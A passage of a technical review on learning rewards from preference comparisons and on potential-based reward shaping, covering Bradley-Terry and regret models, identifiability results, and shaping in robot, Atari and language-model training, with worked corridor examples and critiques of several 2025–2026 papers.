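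People sometimes press the wrong button, and under the plain formula one such mistake can produce a large loss. If the segments' reward sums differ by 10, the formula gives the worse segment almost no chance of being chosen, so choosing it by mistake produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. The worse segment then always has at least a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 3.

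They also fitted several reward models to different random samples of the judgements and averaged the models' normalised scores. They then asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This is a rough way to find informative questions, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

The reward model can be a decision tree instead of a neural network. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) fitted trees with around 20 leaves, small enough for a person to read. Their program first uses the comparisons to estimate a return for each trajectory. It then sets each leaf's reward to an average of these returns, giving more weight to trajectories that spend more time in that leaf. It chooses the tree's rules with a cruder loss, which counts the comparisons the model orders wrongly, regardless of the size of each error.

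A margin loss is another alternative to Bradley-Terry. Its simplest form is

max(0, m − (S of the preferred segment − S of the other))

where m is the margin by which the preferred segment should win. With m = 0.5 and sums of 2 and 1, the loss is 0 if the judge agrees and 1.5 if not. The Bradley-Terry loss never quite reaches zero, so fitting keeps pushing the two sums apart, while this loss stops once the gap reaches m.

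A fixed margin does not distinguish slight preferences from strong ones. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead combines a Bradley-Terry model with a margin that grows with the difference in quality between two courses of treatment. Computing this margin requires more than knowing which course was preferred, so the method uses a numerical score for each course, derived from clinical notes.

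### Shaping that comparisons cannot detect

Even if a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, several different rewards may predict them equally well. Potential-based shaping provides an example. Take the corridor again, with potentials 0, 1, 2 and 0 for A, B, C and G, and compare two complete trajectories that start in B:

| Trajectory | Task return | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
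| B-C-G | 0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| B-A-B-C-G | 0.729 | −1 | −0.271 |

The shaping terms telescope to −Φ(B) on both routes, so they cancel when we subtract one total from the other. With or without shaping, the difference is 0.171 and the predicted probability that the judge prefers the direct route is 0.54. We therefore can't tell from such comparisons, however many we collect, whether the judge's reward includes the shaping.

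Segments that end in different states are more informative. A single step from B to C and a single step from B to A both have a task reward of 0, so the formula predicts an even split. With shaping, the steps earn 0.8 and −1, and the formula predicts a 0.86 probability that the step to C is preferred. In general, shaping adds γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) to a segment of n steps, which cancels only if it is the same for both segments.

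The sums also have to use the same discount factor as the shaping. Christiano and colleagues added up rewards without discounting. The shaping rewards on the two complete trajectories above would then sum to −1.2 and −1.3, a small difference that would in principle be detectable. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also uses the Bradley-Terry loss but discounts the rewards, so the shaping cancels exactly.

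### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable when the data are unlimited. They call a comparison noisy if the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula with discounted returns and a known level of noise, and noiseless if the judge always picks the higher return. An ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data would serve it equally well. For finding an optimal policy in the same environment, their results are:

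| Data | What the data leave open | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| exact returns of complete trajectories | shaping with potential 0 in every starting state; rewards for steps the agent can never reach | yes |
| noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards for unreachable steps | yes |
| noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | rewards for impossible steps | yes |
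| noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | at least the same as for noisy ones, plus the scale of the reward | not always |
| noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least the scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero | not always |

The shaping in this table leaves the optimal policies unchanged, by the potential-based shaping theorem. It can still affect how fast an agent learns, and the person who collected the comparisons did not choose it.

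A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount. The gamble is better if the prize is 11, and the safe action is better if it is 9. In both cases, a judge who never makes mistakes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the comparisons cannot reveal which action is optimal.

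If the judge is noisy, so that a difference of 10 in reward counts as 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge prefers winning to safety 75 per cent of the time when the prize is 11 and 71 per cent of the time when it is 9. We can therefore infer the size of the prize from how often the judge makes mistakes.

The problem can arise without chance. In a variant of another of their examples, an agent can leave a room by one step with a reward of −10 or by two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step exit has the higher total reward. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the one-step exit would have the higher total. But a noiseless judge who compares single steps prefers a step of the two-step exit in both cases.

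These results depend heavily on the form of the noise. To learn that the judge chooses winning 75 per cent of the time rather than 71, the program would need many answers to the same question, and the judge's mistakes would have to follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues point out that few other kinds of noise reveal the size of differences. The noiseless case also occurs in practice, because researchers often test their methods with a synthetic judge that always picks the segment with the higher task reward.

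### The missing constant

Comparisons of fragments look almost perfect in the table because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length, including empty ones. A noisy judge can then compare a single step with an empty fragment. If the judge picks the step 73 per cent of the time, the step's reward must be 1.

Real procedures usually compare segments of equal length. Knox and colleagues show that such comparisons can't detect a constant c added to every reward if the sums are undiscounted. Both segments gain c times their length, so the difference between their sums and the predicted preference stay the same. But the constant can change the optimal policy when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, as adding 0.2 to every reward did in the corridor. For example, if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches its destination, a fitted reward of +1 per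 step would reward the agent for delaying its arrival.

Several common practices avoid or hide this problem. Many experimenters make all episodes equally long, so the constant adds the same amount whatever the agent does. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to have a mean of zero, a choice of constant that the comparisons do not support. Bewley and colleagues forced all estimated returns to have the same sign. This is also a convention, and the choice of sign matters because an agent that can only lose reward has a reason to end the episode early.

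A better remedy is to extend segments past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 on each added step. The constant then applies to fewer steps in a segment that finishes early, so comparing that segment with one that does not finish gives information about the constant.

Comparisons of single steps also give no information about the discount factor. If an agent can earn a reward of 1 now or 2 ten steps later, waiting is better only if γ is above about 0.93, but a judge who sees each rewarded step separately would give the same answers for any γ.

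### Judging by regret

So far the judge has compared sums of reward, but Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so the car loses no reward. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall and loses some reward. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

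Their alternative is that people judge by regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. The regret of one step is V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a), which is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and the probability of preferring segment 1 is

1 / [1 + exp(regret of segment 1 − regret of segment 2)]

When every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the values of the states in between cancel, as potentials do. This leaves

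regret = V∗(first state) − [sum of rewards + V∗(last state)]

so the judge takes into account where a segment starts and where it ends. Suppose a van pays 1 per move until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it making two moves towards the destination, and another shows two moves away. Both sums are −2, and the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, two for the wasted moves and two for undoing them, so the regret model gives the first clip a probability of 0.98.

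When outcomes are uncertain, regret does not depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether the ticket wins or loses, but a judge who compares summed rewards prefers the trajectory in which it wins.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons by regret always determine the optimal policies, with or without noise. The segments ranked below no other segment are exactly those with zero regret, and they contain exactly the optimal actions. Any reward that reproduces the judge's ranking must therefore have the same optimal actions. Comparisons by regret also avoid the problem of the missing constant, because adding a constant that changes the optimal policy also changes which segments have zero regret.

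To test which model describes people better, they taught volunteers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid for each move. The volunteers learned these amounts as sums of money and then compared pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people. On judgements held out from fitting, the average loss was:

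| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| even guess | 0.69 |
| summed reward | 0.62 |
| regret | 0.57 |

The regret model's loss of 0.57 is what a model would get by giving each actual answer a probability of 57 per cent. The equivalent probability is 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for guessing. Regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does, but many of their choices fit neither. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which is more direct evidence that they consider more than the sum.

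The rewards fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than those fitted with the summed-reward model when there were few judgements. With many judgements, both models did well, though the researchers had collected extra pairs to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, the summed-reward model did worse than acting at random.

The regret model is harder to use because computing regret requires the optimal values for the reward being fitted, and these change every time the reward is adjusted. Knox and colleagues approximated them with a set of policies prepared in advance, which is practical in a grid world but hard to scale up. The model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

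### The optimal advantage as a shaped reward

If people judge by regret, most preference learning has used the wrong formula, yet it often works. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. The two models have the same form. One adds up the reward of each step, and the other adds up minus the regret of each step, which is the optimal advantage

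A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s)

A program based on summed rewards fits a function that scores each step, so that the total score over a segment best predicts people's judgements. If people judge by regret, that function is the optimal advantage, and the program incorrectly uses it as the reward.

The mistake is surprisingly harmless. Zou and colleagues showed that shaping the task reward with the ideal potential, Φ = V∗, makes the average reward for an action Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), which is the optimal advantage. An agent that trains on the exact optimal advantage therefore has the same optimal policies as one that trains on the task reward. This holds for any discount factor the agent uses, because the best achievable return from every state is 0.

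The agent could take the action with the highest advantage in each state, so it does not need to train. Training on the advantage as if it were a reward leads to the same behaviour, but only after trial and error.

An agent that takes the action with the highest fitted advantage can behave differently from one that trains on the fitted advantages as rewards. Suppose the comparisons don't determine the additive constant, and the fitted values are all 0.2 too high. In the corridor, each step right then scores 0.2 instead of 0, stepping left from B scores 0.029 instead of −0.171, and stepping left from C scores 0.01 instead of −0.19. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action still steps right everywhere and reaches the goal. For an agent that trains on the scores as rewards, with γ = 0.9, entering G from C earns 0.2, but going back and forth between C and B forever earns (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2)/(1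 − 0.81) = 1, so it never reaches the goal.

Knox and colleagues predicted that loops would explain most such differences. If some loop has a positive total score, an agent trained on the scores avoids ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent tries to end the episode, even in a task where it should continue. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using synthetic judges that followed the regret model. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of these matched the prediction. In the other two, both approaches were close to optimal.

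Continuing segments past the end of an episode helps here too. In 30 other grid worlds, it brought the best score in each state closer to 0, its correct value, but not all the way. The program could make the best score exactly 0 by subtracting it from all the scores in that state. Knox and colleagues advise against this because the subtraction could change the optimal policies if people had in fact judged by summed reward.

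In grid worlds, tabular Q-learning also learned faster from the fitted advantage than from the task reward, and faster still from the exact advantage. This speedup may not carry over to neural networks, since PPO gained no reliable benefit from the same ideal potential in the trading game. The experiments show what would happen if people judged by regret, but they add no evidence that people do, because all the judgements came from a program that followed the regret model.

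A more serious drawback is that the optimal advantage is specific to one environment. Suppose someone rebuilds the corridor so that stepping left from B leads straight into the goal. Under the task reward, stepping left is now best, but the old advantage still scores it at −0.171, so the agent keeps stepping right. Ordinary shaping with the old V∗ would avoid this problem because it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. Stepping left would earn 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and stepping right would earn 0. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that data that depend only on action values cannot guarantee a usable reward after the transition probabilities change, at least if rewards may depend on the next state. Judgements by regret are data of this kind.

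The regret account also changes how to interpret the training of chatbots on human preferences. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, so each segment is a single action. Developers then train the model to produce high-scoring responses, ignoring the effect on later turns of the conversation, as if γ were 0. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards are meant to add up over a conversation. If the score is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring response is correct, and the same code needs no assumption about γ.

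### Steering the judges

Researchers can also keep the formula and try to get people to follow it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in the delivery game. They showed some people the summed reward or the regret of each segment, which is possible only when the researchers already know the reward. They taught others to calculate one of the two quantities. For a third group, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to compare summed rewards, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to compare regret.

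Each cell below gives the percentage of judgements that the intended model predicts correctly, first for people whom the researchers did not steer and then for those they did:

| Method | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| showing the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| teaching, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| teaching, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
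| changing the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

All four shifts towards summed reward were statistically significant, but only the first two towards regret were. One reason is that people already leaned towards regret. In every row, regret predicts the unsteered group's judgements better than summed reward does, which supports the earlier finding. People who had learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game also reported more trouble concentrating. The groups were small, with about 40 people each in the first experiment and 9 or 10 in the others.

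Questions can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, the researchers wanted people to judge by how much a segment improved the van's prospects, luck included. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not towards the intended model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it may be worth deliberately collecting both judgements of outcomes, which show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions, which show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

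Better agreement with the model usually led to better fitted rewards, with one exception. People who had learned to sum rewards were much more consistent in doing so than the control group, yet the summed-reward model fitted poor rewards to their judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the missing constant was the cause, because they had generated the segments at random and few ended early. They added 50 synthetic comparisons in which one segment reached the destination in fewer than three steps and the other did not finish. With these, the summed-reward model produced near-optimal policies more often for every group and every amount of data.

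## Learning the potential instead of the reward

When an agent trains on a reward model, the model's mistakes become part of the objective. If a task reward already exists, the designer can keep it and use the learned scores only as a potential. Bad scores may then slow learning, but the potential-based shaping theorem guarantees that they cannot change which policies are optimal.

Suppose a learned model scores the corridor's cells 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C. If the agent receives the score of each cell it enters as an extra reward, walking straight from A to G earns 1.88, while moving between B and C forever earns 5.63. If the scores are used as potentials instead, with G's potential set to 0, shaping adds a total of −0.1 to every route from A. The direct walk then earns 0.71 and is still the best route.

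### The agent's own values as a potential

The ideal potential is V∗, which the agent does not know, but it does have an estimate that improves during training. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use that estimate. At every update the potential is

Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

and η is a fixed number that sets the strength of the shaping. The target for Q(s, a) becomes

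r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′)

This potential depends on what the agent has learned so far, which is the case for which Bahrpeyma found no general proof. Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for it directly. If the program updates all estimates together, each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by a factor of at most |η| + γ|1 + η|. This factor is below 1 when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), and the estimates then settle at

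Q(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − ηV∗(s)/(1 + η)

The amount subtracted is the same for every action in a state, so the optimal policies are unchanged. The potential itself settles at ηV∗/(1 + η). (The theorem as printed leaves out the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it.)

The proven range of η allows very little shaping. At γ = 0.99, η must stay below about 0.005, so the final potential is at most 0.5% of V∗. The Atari experiments used η values from 0.5 to 10, which are 100 to 2,000 times the limit.

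Larger values of η can make the estimates diverge. For example, if a state's only action ends the episode with a reward of 1, the target with η = 2 is 1 − 2V. An agent that sets its estimate to the target at each update goes through 0, 1, −1, 3 and −5. If it moves only a tenth of the way each time, it settles at the correct value of 1/3. Neural networks also learn in small steps, which may be why the large values of η worked in practice.

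Adamczyk and colleagues added the potential to DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, and trained the resulting agent on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The median score rose from about 45 to 60 per cent of a human player's. With the best of six values of η for each game, the score improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in five, but fell in six. Picking the best value for each game exaggerates the gains, because with five runs per value, one will often look good by luck. An η of about 2 worked best overall.

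Some of the gains may come from a higher effective learning rate rather than better guidance. For a learner that estimates only the values of states, Adamczyk and colleagues show that their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. At η = 2, this triples the learning rate, and they did not retune the learning rate for the unshaped agent. DQN learns action values, so the equivalence is only partial. In the corridor with η = 2, for example, the value of B falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but stepping right is still worth 0.171 more than stepping left. The difference between the actions is larger relative to the values, which might make it easier for a network to learn.

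This potential also contains no outside knowledge. If an agent's estimates all start at 0, the potential is 0 everywhere until the agent finds its first reward, so the method does not help it find that reward, which is the hardest part of a sparse-reward task.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train a potential on the judgements of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model has already learned what open drawers and pressed buttons look like, so the designer writes only a short goal, such as "Open a drawer."

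The agent first explores for 10,000 steps without shaping. After that, every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience. For each pair, it asks the model to describe what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, and to say which is closer to it. The model can also answer that there is no difference. A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 judgements.

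A second network then learns a score for single images, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as for trajectory preferences. The program maps the score to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. The factor keeps potentials next to the goal below the goal's reward of 1, as the pair had earlier found they should be. Comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined, but this constant cannot change the optimal policy because the scores are used only to compute a potential.

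They tested the method on seven tasks with simulated robot arms, with five runs per method. The agent earned 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position and 0 otherwise. They compared the method with this sparse reward alone, a hand-written dense reward, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. For a fair comparison, they added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F.

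| Task | Correct judgements | Score as potential | Score as extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| press a button | 59% | clear gain | learned poorly |
| open a window | 55% | clear gain | similar gain |
| open a drawer | 48% | slight gain | worse than sparse reward |
| open a door | 49% | slight gain | worse than sparse reward |
| open a microwave | 75% | gain | similar gain |
| turn on a burner | 70% | gain | learned poorly |
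| flip a light switch | 60% | gain | learned poorly |

The judgements about the drawer and the door were no better than guesses, since always choosing the same image would be right 49.5 per cent of the time. The model used for the first four tasks chose whichever image came second in 81 to 94 per cent of cases. The potential still did no harm, and on the button task agents trained with it learned faster than those trained with the hand-written reward. Learning was slower and less reliable in the last three tasks, which take place in a cluttered kitchen, even though the judgements there were more accurate.

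To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and ran the door task 20 times per setting. Agents learned faster when the judgements were more accurate, with gains from about 60 per cent accuracy upwards. But agents whose judgements were always wrong started slowly and still came out ahead of agents with the sparse reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may improve exploration. The agents also had different replay buffers, of a million steps for those with the sparse reward and 200,000 for those with the potential. Without a control for this, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the model's knowledge of the goal.

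### Checking the claim of invariance

Müller and Kudenko base their claim of policy invariance on the 2012 theorem about changing potentials. But their program does not follow the theorem's scheme, because after each revision of the potential it recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored steps with the new one.

The natural reading of the algorithm is that this covers both potentials in each step, although that isn't stated explicitly. Under that reading, the optimal policies are preserved, but by the 1999 theorem for fixed potentials rather than the theorem the paper cites.

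The critic has to learn V − Φ, which changes with each of the roughly 250 revisions. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that these changes may hinder convergence. The effect is probably largest before the agent first succeeds, because the potential never exceeds 0.9, while staying at the goal has a value close to 100 at their discount factor of 0.99.

The condition on terminal states is harder to check because episodes in these tasks end only when they run out of steps, after 500 steps or, in the kitchen, 280. Their formula sets the potential to 0 in terminal states, so whether it should be 0 in the last state depends on whether the learner treats the time limit as the end of the task or as an interruption. Using the wrong rule would change the return from the start of an episode by at most 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.05 in the kitchen, so the practical effect is probably small.

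### Potentials in language-model training

When a language model writes a response, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, a line of proof or a call to a tool such as a search engine. The task reward usually comes at the end, from a check of the final answer. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

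If GRPO receives only one total reward per response, correct potential-based shaping has no effect. Without discounting and with a final potential of 0, shaping subtracts Φ(prompt) from every response's total. If the prompt's potential is 0.3, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.7 and −0.3, and both are still 0.5 away from their average. Shaping can make a difference only if the program credits individual steps separately or if the shaping departs from the potential-based form.

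The shaping reward in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does not preserve the set of optimal policies, although the paper claims policy invariance. The potential is a score for the quality of the reasoning, set to 0 for the prompt, so the shaping rewards over a response sum to the score of the finished response. Because this final potential is never subtracted, the shaping amounts to an ordinary bonus at the end. Even a bonus too small to lift a wrong answer above a correct one changes the set of optimal policies, since it favours some correct responses over others.

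The conditions are easier to meet when the potential never changes. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a pretrained model of response length. It recommends freezing the model before using it as a potential, and applying the same discount factor to the return and the shaping.

A subtler error can arise when the potential depends on a plan. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress towards the current one, g. The shaping reward is

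γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal in both terms. Suppose the agent picks up a key, so that its score for "get the key" is 1, and the plan moves on to "open the door", for which its score is 0.1. The agent has gained 0.9 × 1 for arriving in this state but loses only 0.1 on leaving it, or 0.09 after discounting, and keeps 0.81. If it can make the planner issue easy subgoals again and again, it can collect this surplus repeatedly. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

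Hounwanou and colleagues tested their claim on a three-state task with four different potentials, and the optimal policy stayed the same with each one. But the subgoal never changed in that task, so the test could not reveal the problem. The terminal state also kept a nonzero potential. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the reported value was 0.71, whereas it would have been −0.1 if the terminal potential had been 0.

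### Credit for search steps

An agent that answers questions by searching the web may make dozens of tool calls before anyone checks its answer. In *TIPS*, Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026) reward each round of reasoning and tool use by how much it raises the likelihood that a teacher model assigns to the correct answer. They describe this guidance as policy-invariant, which requires the last reward to subtract the potential the agent has built up, because the likelihood does not reset when the episode ends.

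*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure but does not claim that it preserves optimal policies. A frozen copy of the starting model computes a gap, which measures how improbable the correct answer is given the text so far. The credit for each tool call is the logarithm of the factor by which it reduces the gap. If the gap goes from 4 to 2, stays at 2 and then falls to 1, the credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69. They add up to log 4 ≈ 1.39 however many useless searches the agent makes in between.

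But an agent that finds the evidence and then gives a wrong answer keeps the 1.39, whereas shaping with a true potential would subtract it again. The method also averages credits over several turns and adds part of the final result to the last turns, and Tao and colleagues say this gives up the exact cancellation. It then reinforces each turn directly with the resulting credit, without adding up everything that follows, so the telescoping argument, which concerns total rewards, does not apply. Training raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, but this compares the method with no training, not with training on the final result alone.

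### Credit for steps in Lean proofs

Lean is a program that checks formal proofs, which consist of steps called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean's error messages to assign credit to individual tactics. If the proof is correct, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05 and later ones score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's average success rate from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO credit at the first token of each tactic.

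Kim and Yun relate these scores to an ideal potential, the probability that the model can still complete the proof. This probability rises with each sound step and drops to 0 at the first error. They also show that the scores along any one proof can be written as differences of a potential, but this is true of any sequence of numbers, and the potential they construct depends on how the proof ends. The same opening tactic scores 1 in a proof that succeeds and −0.05 in one that fails, so no function of the state alone can produce both scores. Kim and Yun therefore do not claim that the scores preserve the optimal policy.

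They tested two models with seven billion parameters on olympiad-level problems (MiniF2F) and university-level ones (ProofNet). The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 64 attempts:

| Model | Test | Before | Reward for whole proof | With credit for tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| | ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
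| | ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The gains are small, but assigning the extra credit takes almost no additional work, since Lean checks the proofs anyway. However, Lean checks only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps. In one failed proof, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into an equation and then used a tactic that could not solve the remaining goals. Only that last tactic received the larger penalty, although the whole approach was unproductive. The ideal potential would have stayed low throughout.

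### Subgoal rewards for web agents

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train agents to carry out tasks on websites. A larger model splits each task into subgoals, and a critic P learns from successful runs to estimate progress from 0 to 1. Halfway between the first and second of three subgoals, for instance, progress is 0.5. The added reward is

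α[P(s′) − P(s)]

which differs from a potential-based reward in two ways. It lacks the discount factor, as in the experiments with the running humanoid, and the critic learns a value of 1 at the end of a successful run instead of 0. An agent that fails after making progress therefore keeps some of the bonus. Suppose α is 0.5, a cautious policy always stops at a progress of 0.8, and a bold one completes the task 20 per cent of the time and otherwise makes no progress. Ignoring discounting, the cautious policy earns 0.4 and the bold one 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the agent learns to be cautious and never succeeds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not follow strict potential-based shaping, although they also say that the critic does not bias the optimal policy away from completing the task.

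On 165 tasks, an agent based on the Gemma 3 model succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent when Wang and colleagues removed the progress critic and 31 per cent before reinforcement learning. The trained agent got stuck partway through a task less often but stopped at a wrong answer more often.

### The need for a correct task reward

The task reward partly explains those wrong answers. During training, another language model judged whether the agent had succeeded. Wang and colleagues report that this judge often approved a run because it had reached the right page, without checking the details of the answer. A perfect potential would not have fixed this, because it would have preserved the judge's mistakes.

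The other methods check success more reliably, using the position of an object in a simulator, a known answer or a proof checker. In all of them, recognising success is easier than achieving it, and the potential only has to help the agent achieve it. When nobody can specify success, as with folding a shirt neatly, there is no task reward to keep. A potential learned from people's preferences would then be useless on its own, because potential-based shaping leaves every policy equally good when the task reward is 0 everywhere. The preferences would have to define the task reward itself, and any mistakes in that reward could again change what the agent learns to do.

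## Learned and hand-written rewards compared in effectiveness and cost

Rewards learned from judgements and rewards written by hand can both contain mistakes. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) trained agents with each kind of reward on the same tasks, which had several ordered stages, and reported that the learned rewards worked better.

### Rankings from a task automaton

RLAF stands for "reinforcement learning from automaton feedback". It uses the training loop of preference learning, but a task automaton takes the place of the human judge. The designer specifies the task as an automaton without assigning rewards to its transitions. A program then scores whole trajectories:

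score = w_s × (subgoals completed in order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal)

The distance is measured from the trajectory's last state. In grids it is the number of steps, ignoring obstacles, and in continuous spaces it is the straight-line distance. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d.

In the earlier row of wood, middle and factory cells, with w_s = 10 and w_d = 1, a trajectory that ends in the wood cell scores 8 because it has completed one subgoal and is two steps from the factory. A trajectory that ends in the middle cell without wood scores −1, and one that ends in the factory without wood scores −2.

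The program uses only the order of these scores. If w_s is larger than w_d times the greatest possible distance, the number of subgoals determines the ranking and distance only breaks ties. In an 8 × 8 grid, any ratio of w_s to w_d above 14 gives the same ranking. This is an advantage over a numerical reward, where the exact ratio between a bonus and a penalty can change what the agent learns.

The program next fits a reward model to the rankings with a margin loss. The model's inputs are the environment state, the automaton state and the action. In the static variant, a random policy generates the trajectories, the program fits the reward once, and the agent trains on it. In the dynamic variant, the program ranks new trajectories from the current policy, refits the reward and retrains the agent, repeating these steps until performance settles. The static variant takes less computation, but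 it depends on what a random policy reaches. If no trajectory gets past the first subgoal, the rankings contain no information about the later ones.

Alinejad and colleagues used six environments:

| Environment | Task |
|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest, 5 × 5 grid | gather wood, stone and iron in order, then craft a sword |
| Dungeon Quest, 7 × 7 grid | collect a key, a sword from a locked chest and a shield, then defeat a dragon |
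| Blind Craftsman, 6 × 6 grid | alternate between wood and factory until three tools are finished, then go home |
| Building Bridge, 8 × 8 grid | collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory |
| Mountain Car Collection, 20 positions | collect three items in order and return to base on limited energy |
| Warehouse Robotics, 12 state variables | fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item and deliver it |

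They compared the two variants with four baselines, none of which learns its reward:

| Baseline | Reward |
|---|---|
| hand-written reward | 3 for a subgoal in order, −1 for one out of order, 9 for the final goal after all subgoals, −3 for reaching it too early, −0.1 per step |
| automaton bonus | 1 for each subgoal, −0.1 for any other step |
| reward machine | 1 for each transition towards the goal, −0.1 per step |
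| logic-guided shaping | 10 for satisfying the formula, −0.1 per step, plus a potential computed from the automaton |

In two of the four grid worlds, the dynamic variant learned most efficiently after enough training. In the other two, both variants were competitive and often ahead. Both beat all four baselines in Mountain Car Collection and Warehouse Robotics. In continuous versions of the grid worlds, both variants also beat the hand-written reward and the automaton bonus.

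### Was it the learning or the distances?

The score that ranks the trajectories is written by hand and takes distance into account. The learned reward can therefore reward an agent on almost every step for getting closer to the next subgoal, which none of the four baselines does. Because the experiment changes both whether the reward is learned and whether it uses distance, the distances alone might explain the result.

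A simple control would be to use the same score as a potential, but Alinejad and colleagues did not train an agent this way. In the row of cells, the task reward could be 1 for completing the task, and the potential could be the number of subgoals completed minus a tenth of the distance to the next, with 0 wherever the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, the three steps of the best walk would then earn 0.82, 0.01 and 0.1, including the task reward, while going to the factory without wood would earn −0.08. The agent would get useful guidance from the start, the optimal policies would stay the same, and nobody would have to rank trajectories or fit a model.

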